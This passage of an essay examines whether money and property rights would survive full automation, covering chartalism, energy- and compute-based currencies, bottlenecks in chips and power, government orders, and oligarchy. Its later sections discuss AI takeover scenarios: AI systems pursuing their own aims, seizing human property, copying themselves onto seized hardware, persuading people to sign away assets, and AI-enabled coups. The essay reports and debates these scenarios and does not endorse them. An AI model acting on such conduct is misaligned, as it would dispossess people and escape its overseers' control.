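Currencies might also survive because states demand them. In *The State Theory of Money* (1905), the German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued that something is money because the state accepts it in payment, whatever it is made of. People who hold this view are called chartalists. Later chartalists, such as the American economist L. Randall Wray, emphasized taxes more. Suppose a state prints notes and requires every household to pay it ten of them a year. Households now need notes, so they work for the state or sell it food to get them. Even people who owe no tax will accept the notes, because they can pass them on to somebody who does.

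British colonial governments in Africa did something like this when they taxed huts and required payment in coin, partly to make people take paid work on farms and in mines. Other cases show that taxes are neither necessary for a currency nor enough to protect its value. Somalis kept using old shilling notes for years after their government collapsed in 1991. The German mark collapsed after the First World War even though people still owed taxes in it. Taxes can create demand for a currency, but its value also depends on how much of it the state issues.

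In the chartalist account, the state taxes people because it wants their labor and goods. A state with its own automated factories and armed machines would want neither from the public. It could give people notes and then collect them back as taxes, but it would gain nothing by doing so. If the state owned every machine, its notes would be much like Mises's coupons, worth whatever the state chose to hand over for them.

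If private owners held the machines, the state might still want their chips and robots. It could demand these directly, as medieval lords demanded grain, but taxing the owners in dollars would be more flexible. The state could decide later what to buy, and the owners could sort out among themselves who supplied it. The dollar would then stay in use because owners would need it to pay their taxes.

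The same tax could give value to a basic income. Suppose the state pays the public 30 billion dollars a year and taxes the owners 30 billion. Owners will sell food for dollars because they need dollars to pay the tax. If the tax ended, they would accept the public's dollars only if they had some other use for them, such as trading with one another. People without wages would therefore rely on the state's ability to make owners pay the tax.

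### Energy and compute as money

Musk's third claim is that physical units will replace money. On a podcast transcribed in Gigafact's *Elon Musk*, he calls energy "the true currency" and points out that no government can create it by passing a law. In October 2026, he suggested that a space economy would measure value in watts and tons, according to InternetUA's *Маск переосмислив гроші* (2026).

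The idea is about a century old. Technocracy, an American movement that became popular during the Great Depression, proposed that engineers run the economy and that energy certificates replace dollars. Officials would add up the energy available for making consumer goods and divide it equally among all adults. The price of each good would be the energy used to make it. The certificates would expire after a fixed period, and nobody could lend them or give them away. They would have served as a unit of account and a ration card, but they would not have been money in the full sense because they could not circulate or keep their value.

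Pricing by energy ignores that a resource's value depends on what its owner wants. In the single owner's plan, a unit of power was worth 2 and a chip was worth 1. If the owner changes her mind and values research runs at 5 and robots at 4, the best plan is still 40 of each, but a unit of power is now worth 1 and a chip is worth 2, even though both are physically the same as before. Hayek wrote that a resource's value index "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing", and watts and tons are properties of that kind. InternetUA cites experts who similarly object that neither power nor mass shows how scarce or useful a product is. A house by the sea takes about as much energy to build as the same house in a desert. If both cost the same, people will queue for the one by the sea, and something other than the price will decide who gets it.

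A currency redeemable for energy would avoid this, because house prices could move freely. A note might entitle its holder to a kilowatt-hour from a particular power station, much as banknotes once entitled people to gold. But it would not be a very good currency. Electricity is expensive to store, and its price varies so much by place and hour that wholesale prices in some regions drop below zero on sunny afternoons. If power stations multiplied as fast as the machines, each note would also buy less land every year. And although nobody can create energy by decree, an issuer can easily promise more kilowatt-hours than it has. Musk also describes Bitcoin as based on energy, but holders cannot redeem a bitcoin for the energy used to make it.

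A watt measures the rate at which energy is produced or used. An owner with 100 kilowatts of generating capacity can produce up to 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so wattage describes a stock of capital. Musk may well be right if he means that owners will compare their strength by counting power stations and tons of material. Wattage would then measure wealth, as acres of farmland did in agricultural societies, but landowners in those societies still used coins.

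Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar proposal for compute in a 2024 podcast interview, suggesting that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a basic income. Everybody would own a share of the computing capacity behind an advanced AI model and could use, resell or donate their share. Rogelberg reports that Altman has since turned away from basic income in favor of "collective ownership", which fits this idea.

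Unlike an energy certificate, a slice of compute could be traded. But computing time cannot be stored, so an hour that nobody uses is lost. The slice would be a small piece of capital that provided an income in computing time, and most people would want to sell some of that time to buy other things. They would still need buyers, and the buyers would need something to pay with. The slice's value would also change as chips and models improved, and a slice of one company's model would be worth little if the company restricted what people could do with it. Altman's proposal is more plausible as a way of sharing wealth than as a replacement for money.

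### What stays scarce

Musk's forecast that robots will satisfy every want fails most clearly for things that robots cannot make more of. The economist Fred Hirsch called many of these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Some are fixed in supply, such as land on a particular coast. Others depend on rank, so even if robots build every owner a bigger space station, only one owner can have the largest.

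Growth makes such things more expensive relative to everything else. Suppose there are 100 houses on a coast, and owners together spend a tenth of their output on them. If that output is worth 10,000 robots, each house costs 10 robots. If output grows to a million robots, each house costs 1,000. By then robots may be so cheap that people give them away, but an owner whose fortune has only kept pace with everyone else's is no closer to getting a house.

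Even the fiction Musk cites allows for this. Rogelberg notes that Musk takes his vision of the future from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people have no money and can have nearly anything they want. In *Look to Windward* (2000), so many of them want to hear a famous composer's new work in person that they start trading favors for seats, and characters joke that they have reinvented money.

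Owners could divide up a coast without using prices. They could draw lots, take turns or go by rank, as Soviet officials often did with country houses. The advantage of an auction is that each house would go to whoever would give up the most for it. But an auction would settle who owns each house only if the losing bidders accepted the result, and an owner with enough armed machines might take a house by force instead of bidding.

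## Which physical assets would be scarce, and who controls them?

Some owners would have more leverage than others when they trade. A fleet of bakery vans and a chip plant are both capital, but someone building a data center needs chips and doesn't need bakery vans. Under full automation, an owner's leverage would depend on whether other owners' machines could run without that owner's assets, and on whether the owner was free to use or withhold them, which legal title does not guarantee.

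### How a bottleneck earns rent

Suppose again that a unit of output needs one chip and one kilowatt of power, and that many competing owners hold each. With 120 kilowatts and 80 chips, the economy can make 80 units, and 40 kilowatts go unused. Chips are the bottleneck, because one more chip would add a unit of output while one more kilowatt would add nothing. Power station owners undercut each other to supply the 80 kilowatts needed, until they earn little more than their running costs. Chip owners keep almost everything else, and whatever they earn beyond the cost of supplying the chips is rent.

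Now suppose the number of chips grows by 75 percent, to 140. Output rises to 120, and 20 chips stand idle for lack of power. The advantage passes to the owners of power, because an extra kilowatt would add a unit of output while an extra chip would add nothing. Chip owners earn almost nothing, even though they have more chips.

This holds only if there are many owners on each side. In the economy with 80 chips, a single owner of all the power stations could choose to supply only 79 kilowatts. Output would fall by only one unit, but power would become the scarce input, and chip owners would have to bid against each other for it. An input can therefore be a bottleneck because little of it exists or because a few owners withhold some of it.

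Substitutes weaken a bottleneck. Suppose the economy with 120 kilowatts and 80 chips also has plenty of old chips, free to anyone, that need two kilowatts for each unit of output. The 40 idle kilowatts can run 20 of them, which raises output to 100. An extra kilowatt now adds half a unit. So does an extra modern chip, because it makes one unit but takes a kilowatt away from the old chips. Owners of modern chips now earn 40 instead of 80, and owners of power earn 60 instead of nothing.

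High rents also attract new supply, so they usually last about as long as it takes to build more of the scarce asset. Full automation would probably shorten that time for chip plants and power stations, since robots could build them, but it would not increase the amount of ore in the ground or speed up government permits.

### The chain behind AI in late 2026

| Input | Main holders | Concentration | Time to add more |
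|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, a Dutch company, for the most advanced lithography machines | One supplier | Years; ASML ships a few dozen a year |
| AI chips | Nvidia is the largest designer, and TSMC in Taiwan the largest manufacturer | High | Two to four years for a new plant |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | Three companies make most of it | Two years or more |
| Electricity | Utilities, private generators and states | Low | A year or two for a solar farm, about ten for a nuclear plant |
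| Sites | Many landowners, but governments grant the permits | Low for land, high for permission | A year or more after the permits |
| Raw materials | China refines most rare earths and nearly all gallium | High in refining | A few years for a refinery, often over ten for a mine |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) | A few AI companies | High until somebody publishes comparable weights | Minutes to copy, months to train a rival |

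China resembles the economy with 120 kilowatts and 80 chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe the country's vast construction of power plants as a possible way to narrow the gap with the United States. But how much compute China can run also depends on its chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. They used satellite images of cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has as much compute as 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard for comparison), with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the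 world, has about 14 times as much compute.

More money would help Huawei only slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of the site so far at $6.4 billion. It projects that by early 2028 the site will have cost $13.3 billion and will have 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is about twice the spending for 74 percent more compute. Huawei's main chip at Horinger has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times that of an H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put its total output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, describes a far larger gap that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not halve. The two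 estimates can't both be right, but China is short of chips under either.

Fixing one shortage can expose another. Huawei has mainly lacked high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

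Chinese developers can substitute their own weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips when they can get them and otherwise train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. Cheap, plentiful power makes that cost easier to afford, as it does with the old chips that needed two kilowatts.

The memory shortage also affects buyers outside AI. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the main chips for working memory and storage. IDC forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*). The number of phones under $200 is falling fastest, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in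 2027. AI companies are outbidding the makers of cheap phones for the same factories, even though most people who buy those phones still have jobs.

IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) warned that the shortage could last well into 2027, but a year later the firm expected no relief before the second half of 2028. In June, IDC (2026) attributed part of the delay to "deliberate supply discipline" among the big producers, who were putting profit ahead of volume. They were holding back supply like the power company that supplies only 79 kilowatts, though less severely.

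Electricity could become a tighter constraint than chips in the United States. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that American data centers will reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese ones more than 24, though they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. They also report that builders in China can add 100 megawatts in 12 months. A contributor to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030, because American data centers would be short of power and China might have mastered advanced lithography by then. This is conjecture, but it agrees with Musk's expectation that factories will make more chips than anyone can turn on. If power became the scarcer asset, rents would move from companies like Nvidia to whoever controlled the power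 stations.

Raw materials matter more because few places refine them than because of what they cost. In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines because they lacked rare-earth magnets, which cost very little compared with a car.

Model weights don't fit the kilowatt example, because running a copy takes nothing from the original. They are scarce only while their holders keep them secret or the law stops others from using them. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If a company's rivals had published equally good weights, it would earn no rent from its own, but anyone running the free ones would still need chips and power.

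### Owning a model without being allowed to run it

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, models it had released three days earlier (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

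The order took effect without anyone seizing Anthropic's assets. The company had the same model weights and chip contracts that evening as it had that morning, and its other models kept running. The government could not switch off Fable 5 itself, and the order worked because Anthropic's staff obeyed it, even though the company thought it unjustified. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, but Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

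Access came back in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let "certain trusted partners" on a list use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for its testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but it is still notable that Anthropic offered computing time and access to its models rather than money.

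The legal basis for the order was thin. The Commerce Department used its power to send exporters confidential letters, which are normally about particular customers who might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, no earlier letter of this kind was as broad. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. The Center for American Progress points out that an executive order issued less than two weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that in October the government still had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

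Five months after the ban, Anthropic went public at $83 a share. The offering raised $81 billion, the most in history, and about $79 billion of that went to the company. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a market value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Much of the money will go into compute. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed through leases and other deals to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months.

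Investors knew about the ban when they bought the shares, so the price should already allow for the risk of another one. They apparently expected any future ban to be short or unlikely, or they would have paid much less. But even with a market value of $1.75 trillion in June, Anthropic could not have legally run Fable 5 for its customers on June 13. A richer company might have ended the ban sooner by hiring more lobbyists, but that is a much weaker advantage than being able to ignore the order.

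### Control of a site against title to it

Different companies often own different parts of a data center. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third the models that run on them. Under leases like Anthropic's, someone else owns the equipment.

A state can own a whole data center without fully controlling it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that companies now sell to governments with twentieth-century oil concessions. Those contracts gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, so a government could be sovereign over an oil field without deciding what happened there. Similarly, a government that buys a sovereign data center owns it and can guard it with soldiers, but may still depend on a foreign company for replacement chips and software updates.

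Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to get a resource and AI companies come to sell one. The buyers of AI probably have less bargaining power than the oil states did, because a driller had to go where the oil was, while a chip company can take its business elsewhere if a government asks for too much.

Local governments have more leverage over the sites. Satellite images show that data centers replaced whole villages in Horinger. Ortutay reports that Texas and Georgia, which had offered incentives for data centers, elected governors in November 2026 who vowed to stop new construction. Land in both states is still for sale, but buyers may soon be unable to build data centers on it.

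### When money is not enough

Governments decide who may buy some of these assets. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered one of ASML's most advanced machines in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. Both the Biden and Trump administrations restricted sales of AI chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, those chips would provide more AI computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could pay for many chips, but they need the US government's approval to buy them legally.

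Grid connections are also often rationed by something other than price. Utilities usually study requests roughly in the order they arrive, and where lines and substations are full, a large customer can wait for years. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. After reopening applications, it gave four applicants about 80 megawatts in 2023, choosing them for things like energy efficiency and what they would bring to the economy. Ireland's grid operator stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to be ready to cut their consumption during grid emergencies, so a connection doesn't guarantee them power at all times.

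There is a good case that money gets around most of these constraints. A company that can't wait for a grid connection can install gas turbines next to its data center, as Musk's AI company did in Memphis. Others have leased sites from bitcoin miners, largely because the miners already had grid connections, so even a place in the grid queue can have a price. Smugglers also get export-controlled chips to some buyers. Firms normally get compute by paying for it, as Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments shows. Governments pay too, and few of them could build an advanced chip plant without the companies that know how.

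The opposing case rests on emergencies. In 1942, the American government stopped the production of civilian cars and soon began allocating steel, copper and aluminum by quantity. Factories still paid in dollars, but a manufacturer without an allotment could not buy metal at any price, much like the Soviet factories that could not buy steel with their rubles. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the president put military orders ahead of everyone else's. If a government came to see AI as decisive for its security, it could allocate chips and electricity the way the American government allocated steel. The order of June 2026 is at least a small step in that direction.

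Both cases can be right, because permission works like the kilowatt in the example. A company needs both money and a permit to build. Investors gave Anthropic $79 billion in a single offering, so for the largest AI companies permission may often be the scarcer of the two. A government can demand more for its permission when there is no substitute. If Texas refuses a data center, the company can try Oklahoma, and the two states may compete for it. But no other office can lift a federal export control, and moving abroad would not free a company that still needed American chips.

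Under full automation, owners might need fewer of these permissions. Export controls work because no country makes everything. Lithography machines come from the Netherlands, advanced chips from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea. An owner whose robots could mine the ore, build the lithography machines and run the power stations in one place would need few imports, so export controls would have little effect. But the mines and power stations would still be on some state's territory, and that state could send inspectors, or send soldiers if the owner refused to let the inspectors in.

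## What would make ownership rights hold?

The owner of a chip plant relies on other people to enforce the deed. If a stranger occupies the plant, the owner goes to court, a judge reads the deed and orders the stranger to leave, and the police carry out the order. If the stranger has more guns than the police, the government can send troops. Owners seldom need this help, because most would-be thieves expect the judge and the police to do their jobs.

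A legal right can have little effect for a long time. In June 2020, the board of Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of the chip designer Arm, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu kept the company's official seal, which he needed to sign contracts on its behalf, and his registration as its legal representative. Although the owners still held all their shares, he went on running the company for almost two years, until local authorities registered somebody else.

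Property rights today depend on a great many people, including judges, police officers and soldiers, being willing to enforce them. If machines did these jobs, property rights would depend on whoever controlled the machines, which might be a handful of people.

### How the rich have defended their wealth

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchy as the politics of defending great wealth. In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), he argues that for most of history, rich people protected their property with their own castles and militias. When modern states arose, the rich gave up their weapons in return for laws that protected everybody's property. He adds that rich people hire militias again whenever a state fails to protect them.

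Winters sorts oligarchies into four types, mainly by who holds the weapons. The examples of the first three come from *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011), a post on the legal blog Balkinization.

| Type | Who holds the weapons | Who governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each rich person separately | Nobody for long | Lords in medieval Europe |
| Ruling | Each rich person separately | Rich people jointly | Mafia bosses, ancient Rome |
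| Sultanistic | One ruler | The same ruler | Indonesia under Suharto |
| Civil | The state | Laws and institutions | The United States today |

Ruling oligarchies tend to break down. Mafia bosses often go to war with one another, and Rome's oligarchy gave way to rule by one man. A ruler like Suharto can protect rich people from each other, but nobody protected rich Indonesians from looting by Suharto's grown children.

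A review in La Vie des idées finds Winters's evidence thin. On Athens, for example, he shows that rich men held the top offices and that poorer citizens left their property alone, but not how holding office protected it. His types of oligarchy are still useful for thinking about full automation. Owners with their own armed machines would return to a warring or ruling oligarchy, while owners who relied on a government's machines would have to hope that the government was bound by laws rather than controlled by a ruler like Suharto.

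Giving up their weapons left rich people exposed to taxation. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and many rich people stopped filing returns. Winters reports that in 1921, people with incomes above $1 million filed at a tenth of the rate they had in 1916. A recession had also cut incomes, so evasion probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A congressman complained that a 65 percent rate raised no more than a 10 percent rate had five years earlier, and Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926.

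Rich Americans won that dispute without soldiers because the government needed many officials to find their income and prove they owed tax on it. Officials may also decide not to look. Donald Alexander, who ran the US tax agency in the 1970s, quashed all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against very rich Americans, according to Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, a review of Winters's newer book. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters cites estimates that $30 trillion to $40 trillion is hidden offshore. Automated inspectors that could read every ledger would make hiding money much harder. A state that controlled such inspectors would probably have more power over owners than the American government had in 1921.

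### When force took wealth, and when wealth commanded force

In 2003, Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, the head of the oil company Yukos, and a funder of opposition parties. That October, armed agents arrested him on his plane in Siberia. The state then billed Yukos for more tax than the company could pay and auctioned its main oil fields to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014, a tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, but the tribunal had no police to collect the money, and Russia has refused to pay.

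In November 2017, Saudi authorities under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government called this a campaign against corruption and later valued the resulting settlements at more than $100 billion in real estate, companies, securities and cash. One of the detainees, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, had large stakes in foreign companies. The Saudi police could not seize those directly, but they could detain him, and he reached an undisclosed agreement with the government before his release.

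Both governments used force to change who owned the assets, but neither abolished property, and markets still determined what the assets were worth. Rosneft sold shares in London less than two years after it took the Yukos fields, and those shares were worth buying only because investors expected Russia to respect Rosneft's ownership of the fields.

The East India Company is the best-known case of wealth that commanded military force. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men. Taxes from Bengal paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. But most of the soldiers were Indians, and in 1857 much of the company's Bengal army mutinied. The British government sent troops to help put down the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

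A company with armed machines would not face a mutiny over pay or religion, but it would still be vulnerable to a government with more machines or to anyone who could get into its machines' software.

### Why a ruler might tax instead of looting

A ruler with enough force to take everything may still prefer not to. Olson (1993) begins *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* by asking why most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang in 1920s China, who taxed them heavily every year, apparently preferred him to roving bandits who robbed them and left.

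The economist Mancur Olson explained this by the bandits' incentives. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose everything produce little. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking only part, because his subjects then have a reason to produce and he can collect again next year. He also gains from building roads. If he takes a third of all income in tax, he gets a third of any increase, so he will keep spending on roads as long as each extra dollar raises national income by more than three dollars.

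This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to last. Olson's rule is that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more than the tax it will yield in his remaining time in power. In the machine economy above, machines worth 200 produce 100 a year, and 20 of that replaces wear. A ruler who taxes half of the remaining 80 collects 40 a year. If he expects to fall after four years, he will collect only 160, so he would do better to seize the machines and sell them for 200. Over ten years, the tax would bring in 400. Owners are safer, then, under a ruler who expects to last. Olson thought they were safest in a stable democracy, because courts there can overrule the government, while nobody can force a dictator to keep his promises.

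The comparison assumes that the ruler could not run the machines as well as their owners do. That is usually true today, since a seized factory needs managers and workers with some reason to work hard. Under full automation, the machines might work equally well for whoever gave the orders. The ruler could then keep the whole 80 a year instead of 40. The longer he expected to rule, the more he would gain from seizing the machines, whereas in Olson's model a long horizon protects owners.

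Taxing would still bring the ruler more than seizure if the seizure did enough damage. In the example, output would have to fall by more than 40 percent, to below 60, to leave the ruler with less than 40 after replacing worn machines. Owners might cause that much damage by wrecking their machines or locking the software. They could also stop investing, but this threat would be weak against a ruler whose machines could build more machines.

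Property rights might also hold if no owner were strong enough to defeat all the others. Olson thought democracies were most likely to emerge where no leader had that much power, as in England after the seventeenth-century civil wars. The rivals there settled for a parliament and independent judges because none of them could do better. Several owners with armed machines might reach a similar truce. Olson also held that small groups can keep the peace by agreement, because each member gets a large enough share of the benefit to make the effort worthwhile.

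But he added that the rivals have to live mixed together. If each can hold a separate territory, they may become several small autocrats instead. Owners with their own self-sufficient mines, power stations and chip plants would fit that description, and property rights between them would work much like national borders. A shareholder with no armed machines would get no protection from such a truce, except as a favor from one of the parties.

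### How the landed aristocracy lost its dominance

Owners could also lose their position without anyone seizing their property. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that Europe's aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital, which was then mainly land, and controlling politics. The new industries needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit. Within a century or two they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully. Millidge expects something similar to happen to people who own capital when AI takes over production, with AI systems in the role of the industrialists.

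Part of his explanation is that the most valuable assets changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and an industrialist could build a second factory with the profits of the first, so people who started with little overtook the landlords. In an automated economy, the most valuable assets may be ones that hardly anyone owns yet.

Investing in every listed company would help only partly, because much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new companies that are not yet listed.

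Millidge also expects value to pass from owners to the people or machines they deal with. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that left the tenant farmer almost nothing. He did not know what a factory on that field would earn, so he charged the going rate for land and the industrialist kept the rest of the earnings. Investors might know even less about companies founded and run by AI systems.

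If the original owners lose just 1 percent of their share of all wealth in each round of growth, they have lost half of it after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have probably kept less than half of the value that new growth creates. But they also keep their old wealth, so their share of the total falls more slowly than Millidge's argument suggests. If the economy doubled in each round and existing owners got half of the addition, the original group would still have 13 percent of all wealth after seven rounds, compared with under 1 percent if it lost half its share each time.

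Millidge's last mechanism is shareholders losing control to managers. Managers know their company much better than its shareholders do, and shareholders with small stakes in many companies have little reason to watch any one of them. He expects this to get worse when the managers are AI systems that are faster and smarter than the shareholders. People could then lose control of companies long before their shares lost any value.

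Critics reply that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. The Grosvenor family acquired fields outside London through a marriage in 1677, London grew over them, and the Duke of Westminster now has a fortune of around £10 billion. But the famous families that kept their wealth are a poor sample of the nobility. Eighteenth-century Europe had three to four million nobles, about 2 percent of its population, and probably very few of their descendants live on rent from land.

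Many British nobles also stayed rich after losing power. In 1909, the House of Lords blocked a budget with new taxes on land. Two years later, the elected government took away the Lords' veto over such bills. The lords kept their estates but could no longer block taxes on them. Millidge accepts that a minor rich person today may live better than a powerful lord did, but his argument is about relative power.

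The comparison is weak in one respect, because the industrialists worked for themselves and could keep the value they gained. AI systems that faithfully served their owners would keep nothing, so the owners would lose no value to them. Millidge's forecast therefore depends on AI systems that pursue their own aims over long periods, and he would like to prevent people from building such systems.

### Whether AI systems would respect people's property

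In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize takes nearly the opposite approach. Assadi wants advanced AI systems to earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose if property rights collapse.

Assadi compares people in an automated economy to Alaskans. Property in Alaska, not counting federal land, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. AI systems that robbed people would damage confidence in property in the same way, even if those people no longer produced anything.

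Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the period from 1918 to 1921 when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned food from peasants. On the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation was only one cause. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work they needed. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a more general form of this objection, that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produced nothing, so anyone still producing would have little to fear.

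Assadi argued that AI systems would have reason to uphold ownership rights because they would themselves become obsolete. An older system that still earned wages could see newer ones overtaking it and expect to live on its savings one day, so it would not want a rule that allowed robbing those who were no longer useful. Filan replied that the most capable systems would have a motive human conquerors lack, because they could run copies of themselves on the hardware they seized. Assadi thought the weaker systems could blow up their own data centers before they were seized, but Filan doubted that this would stay easy once data centers became valuable enough to protect.

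Patel similarly compares humans to pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes give roughly a fifth of their pay to old people they have never met, because paying is easier than emigrating or breaking the law. But American pensioners can vote, and most taxpayers expect to grow old, while AI systems would have no prospect of becoming human.

*On Owning Galaxies* predicts that AI systems might protect one another's property and still take people's. The essay treats property rights as entries in government databases that last only while somebody powerful backs them. Legal systems have drawn such lines before. American slave states enforced white people's property rights for generations while their laws treated enslaved people as property, and white planters did not conclude that their own rights were in danger.

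Assadi replies that most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and that alliances including both people and AI systems are more likely than a war between the two. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would do the most to make them natural allies against people. He contrasts British India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, with Tasmania, where settlers took everything from a people who had no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that expropriation is more likely if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI gradually join the existing economy. In an essay last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of runaway software improvement, which could cause such a sudden change, at 5 to 10 percent. His argument would not apply if a single system outgrew everyone else, because that system would not need anyone's confidence.

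*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also proposes property and contract rights for AI, but relies on trade. It argues that under present law, people and AI systems would each do best by disempowering the other first, and that repeated small, profitable deals would give both a reason not to. Assadi notes that this assumes AI systems would want to hire people, which they would have little reason to do under full automation.

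Today's owners would lose a great deal under his own proposal. People could still own land, chip plants and AI companies, but the AI systems would own themselves. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that systems that invested better than people would then end up with nearly all the capital, even if they never stole any.

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality growing without limit follows from their premises, but he lists several premises that they leave unstated. One is that everybody will keep respecting private property forever and at any scale, up to whole galaxies. Another is that people will still be able to control what their machines do. Trammell and Patel also call for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as a mild way of not respecting property. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on legal title against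 a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

*On Owning Galaxies* adds that an AI system could respect contracts to the letter and still take everything by persuading people to sign their property away. A comment below the essay, apparently by Scott Alexander, describes how ownership might survive anyway. AI companies now try to train their systems to behave like good remote workers, who serve customers well and obey the law. If that training holds as the systems become far more capable, and nobody has time to replace it, the systems might keep upholding existing property rights and money might stay valuable. The essay's defenders answer that rules written for chatbots are unlikely to govern a system that could take over. Nobody can settle this in advance, but the comment's account has the advantage of not requiring AI systems to fear for their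 own property.

Even reliable enforcers would have trouble protecting ownership rights over the distances Trammell and Patel's critics consider. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, neighboring galaxies might not find out for millions of years. The threat of punishment would then deter hardly anyone, so enforcement would have to travel with the settlers.

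### Seizure by the people who command the machines

An AI system that always obeyed orders would never rob anyone on its own initiative, but somebody could order it to. People who seize power have always needed helpers, any of whom could refuse or give the plan away. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the helpers' work.

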